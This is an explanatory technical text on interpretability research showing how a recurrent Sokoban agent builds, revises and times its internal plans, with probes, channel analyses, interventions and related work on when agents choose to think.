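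Decoding the hidden state at each tick shows the plan being built. In some levels a route grew forward from a box, with arrows appearing one after another until they reached a target. In others it grew backward from a target to a box, or from both ends until they met in the middle. Several routes could grow during the same tick, because the network updates every square at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel *bidirectional search*, which works from the start and the goal at the same time. Sokoban suits this kind of search unusually well because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points. MuZero's tree search, by contrast, works only forward from the current position.

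The network also replaced routes that would have failed. In one level, the first decoded plan was to push a box down into a short corridor towards the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could never have reached the side it had to push from next. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaced the arrows through the corridor. In another level, the plan at first had two boxes going to the same target. One of them could reach only that target, and by the fifth tick the plan had the other box going elsewhere.

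Bush and colleagues call this part of their evidence qualitative. It consists of selected examples, many from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see, and they don't count how often each pattern occurs. This matters most for the claim that the network *evaluates* its plans, which their definition of planning requires. Evaluation would make a bad route disappear, but a better route could also have displaced it without the network predicting that the first would fail.

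Bush and colleagues tested this further by changing levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of five examples. They conjecture that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. When they showed the network boards with no agent, it still formed routes from boxes to targets, although it sometimes erased them later.

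### Fifteen extra ticks

Two further experiments measured how the plan forms. In the first, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes, and decoded its plan after each tick. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts in all three layers. The blog post *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* points out that if the network had simply looked up a stored response, there would be no clear reason for that response to keep improving.

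Bush and colleagues interpret the rising score as the plan improving. The score measures how well the arrows predict what the agent later does, so it would also rise if the network settled firmly on a bad plan. A better plan is the more likely explanation, because the agent also solves more levels after thinking steps. Some of the rise may come from the first few ticks, when the network is still processing the board.

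The second experiment is harder to explain that way. In each level, the agent started next to a box that it could push straight onto a target at the entrance to a corridor. Doing so would seal the corridor, which had another box and target at its far end, and make the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues built 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps at the shortest length, and one, two and three steps at the next three lengths.

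The decoded plans suggest why. In examples with the longest corridors, the plan after the first step was to make the fatal push. During the thinking steps, the agent's planned path grew backward from the far box towards the entrance. Once the path reached the entrance target, the plan changed to pushing the nearby box out of the way. A danger estimate spreading along the corridor would not by itself produce a connected path that predicts the agent's later moves, though it could also take longer in a longer corridor.

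To drop the fatal push, the network must somehow reflect that a box in the entrance would block the path. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* describes the network's memory as containing an "implicit" model of the environment that covers the effects relevant to a plan without approximating the game's full dynamics. The label "model-free" accurately describes how researchers built and trained the agent, but it is misleading about what the trained network contains.

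### Changing the plan

The third step used the same probe weights to write to the memory instead of reading it. To make the network represent a square with label k, Bush and colleagues added the weights for that label to the numbers stored there:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

In the two-number example, adding the "never" weights to (0.5, −0.6) gives (−0.5, −0.1). The score for "right" falls from 1.1 to −0.4 and the score for "never" rises from −0.8 to 0.45, so the label flips. If the agent plans with these labels, it should now avoid sending a box that way.

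Bush and colleagues designed two kinds of level, each with a short route and a long route. In the first kind, the agent could take either route to the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In the second, it could push one box to its target by either route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. To make it take the long route, they wrote "never" into the hidden state at the squares of the short route at every step. They also wrote a direction at one square to start the long route, and stopped writing that direction once the agent had entered the square or pushed the box off it. They made 25 levels of each kind, then rotated and mirrored them to get 200 of each.

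An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. This is a demanding standard, because disrupting the network at random might well stop the agent from taking the short route but would be less likely to make it solve the level by the long one. As a control, Bush and colleagues repeated the interventions with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

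| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Steering the agent's own route worked almost every time. Steering a box was less reliable, and in the first layer its advantage over random vectors was only about 25 percentage points. The random results are also quite uncertain, since they average five probes, and for the agent's route the standard deviation between probes was about as large as the average or larger. Some random vectors evidently diverted the agent often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can make it less attractive.

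The probes decoded box directions about equally well from the first and third layers, but changing the third layer was much more effective at altering the agent's behaviour. How well a probe decodes information from a layer is therefore not a reliable guide to how much the agent's behaviour depends on that information there.

These results might have a simpler explanation, which is that writing "never" along the short route works like adding walls and leaves the agent only the other way. When Bush and colleagues wrote only directions, without the "never" labels, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Avoidance therefore explains a good part of the result for the agent's route but less of the result for the box's. In their examples, the decoded plan also changed to follow the long route, even though they had not written in most of it.

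A further set of 200 levels, similar to the corridor levels, provides better evidence that the network works out the consequences of a planned move. The agent solved the vast majority of these levels when given thinking steps and none without. In one version of the experiment, Bush and colleagues wrote into the hidden state only that the agent would step onto the entrance target on its way into the corridor, and nothing about the box beside the entrance. When they made this change in the second layer, the agent solved many levels that it otherwise failed. Solving these levels required pushing that box aside, so the network had apparently adjusted its plan for the box to fit the planned path.

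These interventions show that the decoded labels influence what the agent does over many steps, but not how the network's weights extend or reject a route.

### When the plan appears during training

If the network uses the two maps to plan, it should start to benefit from extra time to think around the time in training when the maps become accurate. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each copy, because the correct labels depend on how that copy plays. They then counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved with five thinking steps than without them.

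In all three layers, copies whose decoded plans improved more over 15 ticks also gained more from thinking steps. This connects the benefit more directly to plan refinement than to the presence of the maps alone.

This is weaker evidence than the interventions. Almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so any two of its abilities are likely to improve together. An untrained agent also behaves erratically, which makes its future moves hard to predict from any representation. The result does rule out the possibility that the agent gained the full benefit of extra time long before it had anything like a readable plan.

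### A test for AI research agents

Bush and colleagues also found preliminary signs of similar planning in other networks and in a second game. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used Bush and colleagues' main result to test whether AI systems can make discoveries without a clear measure of progress, though their paper might look like an independent confirmation of that result. They gave teams of language-model agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans, but withheld Bush and colleagues' findings and access to the web. They had divided those findings into 11 parts beforehand, and used another language model to judge how many parts each final report recovered with supporting evidence.

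Over three runs, the research environment Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 parts, or about 76%. It did best on the probing results and less well on plan formation and interventions. Other systems recovered between 6% and 19%.

This is not an independent rerun. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, the set-up comes from the original, and the language-model agents received a trained network instead of training new ones. The scoring also counts only agreement, so a report with good evidence against one of the 11 findings would get zero for it, just as if the finding had never been tested.

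The result still offers modest support, since the agents had to run their own experiments to support their reports. The 2025 paper may have been in the underlying language models' training data, but other systems using the same models scored low, which suggests that this was not enough to reproduce its findings. Station's agents did not arrive at the claim that plans grow from both boxes and targets. They may simply not have investigated it properly, but it is also one of the claims that the original paper bases on selected examples.

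## How the network builds and revises its plan

Bush and colleagues showed that the DRC's decoded plan influences its moves, but did not identify the weights that extend or remove a route. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for those weights in a DRC(3,3) that their group had trained on reward alone for two billion steps. They worked out a large part, but not all, of how it plans. A later version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

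### Path channels

The DRC stores 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers. Each of these numbers, read across every square, forms a map of the board called a *channel*, so the network has 96 channels. A probe combines many channels. Taufeeque and colleagues instead inspected them one at a time, guessed what each represented and tested the guesses.

| Group | Channels | What the activation at a square represents |
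|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave the square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave the square |
| Combined path | 29 | Two or more of these directions together |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The 59 channels in the top three rows are the *path channels*. If a box-right channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will at some point push a box right from that square.

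Some of these labels are better supported than others. To check them, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activation from the current board and the agent's later moves. The average correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels, compared with 0.21 when they used the board alone, so these channels clearly hold information about the future. For combined path channels it was 0.48, not far above the 0.40 for unlabelled channels, so the boundary between those two groups is rather unclear.

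The DRC keeps separate short-term and long-term channels, so it can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions, which a map with one arrow per square could not do. Short-term channels are accurate for about the next ten steps, while long-term channels are better for later moves, up to about 50 steps ahead.

Suppose the agent will soon push one box right across a square and later push another box down across the same square. The later push appears in a long-term channel well in advance. Until the first push is made, activation in the short-term "right" channel keeps the gate that admits new content to the short-term "down" channel nearly closed. With invented numbers, if the new content is 0.8 and the gate is at 0.05, only 0.04 gets through. After the first push, the "right" activation disappears and the gate might open to 0.9, letting in 0.72 and adding the downward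 push to the short-term plan.

The channels also show how the network can produce moves in the right order from a map that leaves out their order. The network copies each planned push from the box channels to the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. The agent channels also build paths from the agent to the boxes. Four next-action channels then pick out the arrow on the agent's square, and four more spread it across the board, where the final layers read it. At any moment, the network needs only the arrow under the agent. After the move, the new image of the board cancels the arrow the agent just followed.

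### Two squares down and two right

In the level below, the box has to move two squares down and two squares right. A wall in the middle leaves only two routes, and the agent needs seven moves for either.

```
######
#@   #
# $  #
#  # #
#   .#
######
```

The maps below simplify how the plan develops by assuming that each route segment grows one square per tick. The real network passes information through three layers per tick and can extend a route faster. A plus sign means that the "down" and "right" channels are both active at the box.

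```
Tick 1    Tick 2    Later
######    ######    ######
#----#    #----#    #----#
#-+--#    #-+→↓#    #-↓--#
#--#↓#    #-↓#↓#    #-↓#-#
#--→-#    #-→→-#    #-→→-#
######    ######    ######
```

The plan starts with the *encoder kernels*, the convolution filters that connect the image to the path channels. They start segments leading away from the box at its own square, and segments leading towards the target at squares near it. On the first tick, the box's square therefore gets both a down arrow and a right arrow. The square to the left of the target gets a right arrow, and the square above the target gets a down arrow.

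On the second tick, *extension kernels* lengthen all four segments. One set copies an arrow to the next square in the direction it points, which extends a route forwards from the box. Another set copies the arrow to the square behind, which extends a route backwards from the target. Turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight ones, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. After this tick, both routes connect the box to the target.

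Unless stopped, the extension kernels would continue past the end of each route. For example, the down segment on the left spills into the bottom row, which has a wall beneath it, and negative activation from the wall cancels the spill. Spills past targets are cancelled in the same way.

Both routes are now complete, and the box can take only one. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, while each reinforces itself. A toy version of this competition, with d for "down" and r for "right", is

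$$d' = 2d - r, \qquad r' = 2r - d$$

If d starts at 0.50 and r at 0.46, they become 0.54 and 0.42 after one update, 0.66 and 0.30 after two, and 1.02 and −0.06 after three. The small initial lead grows into a clear decision, and the losing route fades. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so plans for later moves stay intact.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the real network on a level with two equally good routes of this kind. Both routes were visible on the second tick, and "down" won at the box's square four ticks later. The tie broke because the "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more than the "right" channel does. When the researchers set the weights connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

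### Erasing a dead end

Now suppose there is also a wall above the target:

```
######
#@   #
# $  #
#  ###
#   .#
######
```

The route to the right now leaves the box stuck in a corner, with walls to its right and below it, so no segment can grow up from the target to meet the route there. The extension kernels copy negative activation as well as positive activation, so the negative value at the wall spreads back along the row to the box. If "right" had started ahead of "down", at 0.50 to 0.46, losing 0.10 would put it behind, and the competition would then remove it.

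The network's revision of its plan amounts to *backtracking*, the step in a conventional search that abandons a failed line and returns to an earlier choice. Taufeeque and colleagues followed it in a 20-by-20 level. A route growing backwards from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned a corner and ran into a wall. Negative activation then spread back towards the junction and weakened the failed branch. The other branch grew in its place and joined the segment coming from the box. According to the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, the correct route was in place 12 ticks after the failed one reached the wall.

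The researchers then forced the activation at the wall to be positive. The failed branch remained, and the plan ran straight through the wall. Bush and colleagues' evidence left open whether bad routes disappear because they fail or only because better ones displace them. This result shows that, at least in this level, the failure itself removed the route.

The research began with a simpler network that also spreads negative values from dead ends. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a recurrent network trained on 9-by-9 mazes, with the correct path supplied as the answer, and then applied to a 33-by-33 maze. The network's output at each step suggests that it marks the start and goal as positive and the dead ends as negative, then spreads both values until only the path remains, but no interventions were used to confirm this mechanism. These mazes have only one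 path between any two points, so the network never has to choose between two good routes. The DRC must make such choices, so it also needs competition.

### Removing and changing path channels

If the path channels hold the plan, the network should do much worse when it can't carry their contents from one step to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues removed this stored information by replacing the channels' activations with those of a network that had seen only the previous image and had no earlier memory. The channels could still take part in the current step's computation, but anything built up over earlier steps was gone.

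On medium levels, doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, because doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The plan is mostly in the path channels, although the others evidently store something useful too.

A separate ablation shows how the plan passes between steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each layer's memory with its average value at the start of every step, the solve rate fell by 21%. When they did the same to each layer's output, the network solved no levels. Most of the information the DRC carries from step to step seems to pass through the layers' outputs rather than their memory, which was designed for long-term storage.

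They also changed path channels directly to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with interventions that used probes:

| Share of interventions that worked | Box moves | Agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Changing path channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Changing activations with a probe | 82.5% | 20.7% |

The probe figures come from the group's 2024 paper, in which Taufeeque and colleagues used a more controlled method than Bush and colleagues' simple addition of probe weights. It adds only as much of the probe's weights p to the activations h as the score needs to reach a chosen level α:

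$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

In the two-number example from the previous section, the activations were (0.5, −0.6) and the weights for "right" were (1, −1), so the score was 1.1. To raise the score to 3.1, the formula adds (1, −1) to the activations, which gives (1.5, −1.6). The researchers also set the scores for the other labels to zero.

The probe figures are best-case scores because they count an intervention as a success if it could send the box or the agent in any of the three alternative directions. The average success rate over individual attempts was only 49.3% for boxes and 7.1% for the agent. Some of the failures were interventions that would have left a box stuck, which the network often did not follow. When the researchers imposed a bad plan and then stopped intervening, the network replaced it with a better one in most cases.

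The channel interventions used the same lenient criterion, so the comparison in the table is reasonably fair. For box moves, the margins of error (2.1 points for channels and 2.5 for probes) overlap, so the small advantage may not be real. For agent moves, changing the channels worked more than twice as often as using the probes.

The probes may have done worse because a probe learns to use any activation that helps predict a future move, including activations the network never uses to choose that move. A change made with the probe then partly alters activations that don't affect the choice, and may miss others that do. The agent results fit this explanation well, but the box results give it little support. The two methods also differ in how strongly they change each activation, which could explain some of the gap.

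Even with channels, interventions on agent moves failed almost half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their test included steps when it was. This would also help explain why Bush and colleagues found the agent's route easier to change than a box's. Their levels for that test offered two ways of walking to the boxes, so the intervention took effect while the agent was only walking. Changing the next-action channels, which are closest to the output, worked in about 99% of cases.

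### A partial world model

The extension kernels encode one piece of a world model, that a box pushed right moves to the next square on the right. Together with the stopping signals, they also encode that walls block boxes. The kernels resemble the filters in a VIN, which also represent the effects of moves as weights on neighbouring squares. The VIN's designers chose that form, whereas the DRC learned it in training without any instruction to model the game.

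Researchers have found only part of a world model in the DRC. MuZero's dynamics function computes the whole next state, but no part of the DRC is known to do this. The DRC extends each box's route separately and has no single representation of the board after a push. The mechanisms described so far also don't fully explain the network's behavior in Bush and colleagues' corridor levels. A route can stop at a box that is already in the way, but in those levels the network rejected a push because the box would be in the way later.

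*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the kernels as "part of a learned transition model", which seems about right.

### Activation as a kind of value

The case for a value function is weaker, though the activations in path channels partly function as one. Bad results at the end of a route lower the activation at its start, and the network chooses the direction with the highest activation. Other parts of the network can promote or suppress a route by adding or subtracting activation.

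A true value function, however, estimates future reward. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version of Sokoban, each step reduces the total reward by 0.1, so shorter solutions earn more. They found that the path channels don't represent this difference. The network usually chooses short routes because their segments connect sooner, and a connected route can then suppress the alternatives. In the four-square corridor, by contrast, value iteration gave one square the lowest value because it was farthest from the reward.

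Turning kernels are weaker than straight ones, so a short route with many bends might take longer to connect than a longer, straighter one. A planner that compared total rewards would choose the short route, but the DRC might not.

The DRC also has a conventional value estimate, which its critic learns during training. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes it by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate depends on the plan, and the network isn't using it to choose between plans.

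The group's claims about how the network evaluates plans have varied. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to look for a representation of each plan's value and found none. They also found no evidence that the network held several plans at once. The 2025 paper had "value function" in its title and the conference slides used the phrase "sort of a value function", but the abstract of the published version doesn't use the term. In the later work, the group showed that two routes can be active together for a few ticks, which corrects the 2024 account, but they still found no separate number representing the value of each route as a whole.

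Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires an agent to evaluate plans by predicting their consequences. Erasing a route because it runs into a wall fits this definition fairly well. Choosing between two open routes by which one connects first fits it much less well, even though this often gives the right answer.

### What the account leaves out

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them in one place as not very useful, and in another as sometimes important and apparently used on harder levels. These channels were among the 37 in the ablation that lowered performance by 10.5%, so the information they carry between steps can't matter much on most medium levels. They might still be important within a step.

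Some of the network's behaviour also remains unexplained. Its routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves steps, but the researchers don't know what makes it switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly altering an obstacle can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

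The individual kernels are also less regular than the example suggests. The clear patterns of forward and backward extension appear when the researchers average many kernels, but most of the individual kernels shown linking box-down channels did not have the ideal pattern. The averages may describe the overall effect correctly, and multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 did let the network solve a level enlarged to 40 by 40. But a description based on averages is less precise than an account of what each weight does.

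The main structures seem to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically. The labelling method was imperfect, recovering the box and agent channels of the original network with an F1 score of 73.7%. It found 28 to 36 path channels in each new network, including both short-term and long-term ones. All four networks also had similar extension kernels, and most showed the pattern of competition between directions.

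In the original network, that pattern appeared very early in training. The researchers tracked it with the score

$$\frac{s - x}{|s| + |x|}$$

where s is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and x is the average weight between different directions. The score was about −1 for the first 10 million steps and reached +1 by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. It reaches +1 as soon as s is positive and x is negative, however small both are, so it shows when the directions began to compete and not how strongly. The weights continued to grow for the rest of training.

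The replication covered the channels, the extension kernels and the competition, but not the backtracking experiment or the ablations. All five networks had the same architecture and played the same game. A network without the DRC's board-shaped memory would have to store its plan in some other form, and might build it differently.

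## How an agent decides when to stop planning and act

The DRC runs three ticks before every move, whether or not its plan is finished. MuZero also runs a fixed number of simulations, and Thinker a fixed number of imagined moves. An agent that chose how long to plan would continue only while it expected the improvement in its later moves to outweigh the delay. To learn this from reward, it needs a penalty for thinking time and some sign that acting immediately is likely to go badly.

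### A learned choice between a policy and a planner

The most direct approach keeps the policy and the planner as separate modules and trains a third component to choose between them. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, built such an agent for five environments, including a simplified Sokoban with three boxes, a maze and a robot arm reaching around obstacles. The reactive policy is a group of four neural networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks in each environment. It does well on those tasks but often badly on the other half. The planner is an A* search with a perfect model of the environment.

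The chooser can take one step with the reactive policy or ask for a short, medium or long plan, which the agent then carries out to the end. A reactive step earns a reward of −1. A plan of k steps earns

$$-\alpha k - k$$

where αk is the time spent planning and k is the time spent moving. At the usual setting of α = 0.5, a four-step plan costs 2 + 4 = 6, so it pays only if the reactive policy would need more than six steps to get equally far. If the reactive policy is about to push a box into a corner, it may never get there, and even an expensive plan is worthwhile.

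The chooser doesn't see the board, because it could then be as lost in unfamiliar situations as the reactive policy is. It receives the policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, for the current decision and the three before it. When there is a fixed list of possible moves, the uncertainty is

$$u = -\sum_j \bar P(j)\log \bar P(j)$$

where P̄(j) is the average probability that the four networks give to move j. If they put 97% on one move and 1% on each of three others, u is 0.17. If two networks are certain of "left" and two are certain of "right", u is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if every network is split evenly between two equally good moves, though planning would then be a waste of time. The score is therefore only a rough guide to whether the policy needs help.

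| Environment | Learned chooser | Always react | Best fixed plan length | Share of choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 (medium) | 44% |
| Door and key | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 (medium) | 24% |
| Robot arm | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 (long) | 77% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 (long) | 51% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 (short) | 20% |

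The learned chooser had the best average return in every environment, but its advantage over the best fixed plan length varied widely. It reduced the total penalty by 59% for the robot arm and by 4% in navigation. The last column understates how much of each episode followed a plan, since one choice to plan covers several moves. In box pushing, always making short plans scored −306.1, much worse than never planning, because the search was too shallow to find a solution and the agent was penalized for every search.

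Labiosa and Hanna removed the chooser's inputs one at a time. In box pushing, the return fell from −24.3 to −73.9 without the uncertainty score and to −110.7 without the earlier observations. The chooser apparently needs information about the agent's progress as well as the policy's confidence. When they raised the penalty for planning, the chooser planned less often but kept roughly the same mix of plan lengths. When they added random errors to the agent's movements, long plans fell from about 20% of choices to 5%, presumably because errors build up over a plan that the agent can't interrupt.

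In a further experiment on three of the environments, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's moves, and the chooser eventually stopped using the planner. This was the right outcome because each environment had only 20 tasks, and the policy could learn them all. MuZero's policy network similarly learned to do much of what its search did. An agent that kept meeting new problems would have more reason to keep its planner.

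The set-up favours planning because the model is perfect and the environment does not change while the planner searches. The penalty for planning also rises in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas the time a real search takes can rise much faster.

An important forerunner is the agent of Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*. It had to fire a spaceship's thrusters once so that the ship would reach a target 11 time steps later, despite the gravity of nearby planets. Before firing, a learned *manager* repeatedly decided whether to act or run another simulation, and which model to use. Its training minimised

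$$L_T = L_P + \sum_{n=1}^{N-1}\tau_{k_n}$$

where L_P measures how far the ship missed the target and each τ is the cost of one simulation. Agents with a fixed number of simulations gained little from more than two or three when there were one or two planets, but needed five to eight when there were four or five. With an accurate model, the manager learned to stop close to the number that gave the lowest total cost. Labiosa and Hanna list this agent among methods that treat planning and reacting as equally fast, but its manager did pay for every simulation.

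### When reward alone makes thinking worthwhile

An agent can also decide when to stop planning without a separate component if thinking is one of the actions its policy can choose. But thinking earns no reward and leaves the world unchanged, so it is not obvious why an agent trained on reward would learn to do it. Hanna and Corrado (2025) studied this question in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* using a *thought MDP*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal description of an environment with states, actions and rewards. A thought MDP adds a *thought state* and *thought actions*, which change only the thought state. The policy depends on both kinds of state, so a thought can change what the agent does next. For a language model, the thought state is the reasoning text it has written so far.

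Hanna and Corrado prove that an agent following an optimal policy never thinks before moving. If an agent thinks k times before a move, discounting multiplies the value of making that move immediately by γ^k. Thinking can therefore help only an agent that has not yet learned the best move.

The four-square corridor from the section on value iteration shows how this works. Entering square 4 earns 1, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the agent initially always walks left in thought state 0 and always walks right in thought state 1. It begins in state 0, and one thought switches it to state 1. The agent learns by *policy iteration*, which repeatedly works out the value of the current policy and then changes each choice to the best available one.

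In the first round, an agent in square 1 that moves right and then returns to its old habit earns nothing. If it thinks first, it will walk to the goal, which is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, so it learns to think. In square 3, moving right earns 1 immediately and thinking first is worth only 0.9, so it learns to move. Its choices in thought state 0 develop as follows:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
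|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left | Left | Left |
| Round 1 | Think | Think | Right |
| Round 2 | Think or right (tie) | Right | Right |
| Round 3 | Right | Right | Right |

Thinking helps at first because it lets the agent use a better habit it already has. Once the agent has also learned to walk to the right in thought state 0, thinking only delays the reward. Hanna and Corrado found the same pattern in a ten-square version, where thinking had disappeared after ten rounds.

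In general, policy iteration chooses a thought that leads from thought state τ to τ' only if

$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') > \max_a q(s,\tau,a)$$

where v is the value of continuing from the new thought state, and q is the value of taking action a now and then following the current policy. The same condition tells the agent when to stop. With γ = 0.9, another thought has to raise the expected return by more than about 11% to make up for the delay. If the agent had the same habit in both thought states, no thought could do this. Reward can therefore teach an agent to think only if its starting policy already contains something better for a thought to bring out.

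An agent that learns by trial and error must also come across the useful thought. Suppose its default habit reaches the goal once in 1,000 attempts, and the better habit, which the right thought triggers, reaches it once in 20. If the agent tries that thought one time in ten, it succeeds this way about once in 200 attempts, five times as often as by default. Hanna and Corrado prove that when the chance of trying the thought multiplied by the better habit's success rate is higher than the default success rate, thought actions lower a theoretical bound on how hard the task is to learn.

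These results assume that rewards are never negative, since an agent could otherwise think just to delay a penalty. They also assume that the environment does not change while the agent thinks.

Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the first requirement, that thoughts lead to better answers. They asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without the running totals in the prompt. The totals helped every model, and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 5% to 96%. But Hanna and Corrado supplied correct totals, so the models only had to do the last addition. The test shows that the models can use good thoughts, but it didn't measure how often they would produce them.

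The second test trained a network to think by producing letters. The network first learned to imitate an agent that wandered between two corners of a 5-by-5 grid and produced the letter A or B to mark which corner it was heading for. It then had to learn a new task, in which it earned a reward only for visiting one corner and then the other. It learned much faster when it could produce the letters than when the researchers blocked them, and networks without the earlier training never learned the task. One trained agent produced A, walked to the first corner, produced B and walked to the second. Even with the letters blocked, the pretrained network made some progress, because after a few moves towards a corner it tended to keep going there.

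None of this requires look-ahead. The letter A contains no imagined future, so the agent would not count as planning under Bush and colleagues' definition.

### Imagined routes that cost time

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes an agent that looks ahead when it plans. The agent is a recurrent network of 100 units that navigates mazes on a 4-by-4 grid. In each 20-second episode, it has to find a hidden goal and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points.

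At every decision, the network can either move or imagine a route of up to eight moves. It draws the imagined moves from its own policy, and a learned world model predicts where they lead. The network then receives the route, and whether it reached the goal, as extra input. In simulated time, a move takes 400 milliseconds and an imagined route takes 120, with no other penalty for planning.

After training, the network chose to imagine a route in about 30% of its decisions. Each episode had roughly 19 imagined routes and 44 moves. The network would have had time for 50 moves without imagining routes, so it gave up about six moves to make the others more useful.

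Unlike the agent in the corridor, this network kept planning after training, probably because its capacity was limited. There were about 270 million possible combinations of maze and goal, and the network's weights were fixed after training. A perfect policy would give the best move in every maze without planning, but a network of 100 units probably can't store such a policy. Hanna and Corrado's proof doesn't limit what a policy can store, and they suggest limited capacity as a subject for later work.

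Jensen and colleagues compared five trained networks with 94 people who played the same game online. They estimated each person's thinking time by allowing for their normal response delay, measured in episodes that displayed the best route. People and networks both spent longer thinking when they were far from the goal and before the first move of a new trial. People also took longer in positions where the networks were more likely to simulate a route. The networks were trained on reward, not on human response times, so the similarity was not a result of fitting them to the human data. However, the similarity is only modest evidence that people plan in this particular way, because most theories of planning would also predict longer thinking for longer routes.

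Jensen and colleagues' network learns when to imagine a route, but the programmers fixed how the route unfolds, its maximum length and the form in which the network receives the result. Thinker, by contrast, learns which futures to imagine but has to imagine a fixed number of moves.

### Walking in circles

The DRC has no built-in way to choose extra thinking time, but it seems to have learned one. During ordinary play, the agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *pacing*. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so a four-step loop reduces the reward by 0.4 and gives the network 12 more ticks. Without discounting, the loop raises the expected return if it increases the chance of finishing the level, which earns a reward of 10, by more than four percentage points.

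The loops could of course be mistakes. Taufeeque and colleagues examined 13,702 of them on medium levels and found that most began within the first five steps, when the plan is least complete and a careless push can do the most damage. On hard levels, they used a probe to decode the network's plan for the boxes and compared steps in loops with other steps at the same point in an episode:

| | Steps in loops | Other steps |
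|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the decoded plan (at the start of the loop) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Improvement in F1 score per step (percentage points) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Growth of the plan per step (squares) | 2.03 | 1.37 |

So loops tend to begin when the plan is poor, and the plan improves faster during a loop. But a poor plan has more room to improve, so the faster improvement alone doesn't show that the loops serve a purpose.

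When the researchers gave the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. In a second test, when the agent was about to begin a loop, they made it stand still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it had originally taken after the loop for 30 steps or more. The agent evidently needed only the time that the loop provided.

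An agent that merely wandered while its plan was unfinished would probably pass both of these tests too. To find out whether reward encourages the delay, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the networks stood still, while the total number of steps spent on loops and standing still stayed about the same. This is the best evidence that the networks were delaying to get more time to plan, since they switched to the form of delay with the smaller penalty. The networks solved between about 60% and 70% of medium levels, depending on the penalty, so changing it may also have affected how well they played. A few loops remained even when the penalty for standing still was small, and some of these may be accidental.

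Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, first reported that the benefit of extra thinking time appeared early in training and then slowly faded, but only on easier levels. The fuller analysis found that most of the benefit had appeared by 70 million training steps. It grew a little more until about 200 million, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

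Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that forced thinking steps helped the network less on medium levels because it had become better at deciding when to take its own time. It may also have become better at solving those levels, which would leave fewer failures for extra time to prevent. A rise in pacing over the same period would favour their explanation.

The DRC's switch from planning to acting therefore differs from all the designed ones. The network gets more time to plan only by choosing actions that don't move the boxes. The experiments show the benefit of this delay but don't identify what inside the network starts or ends it.

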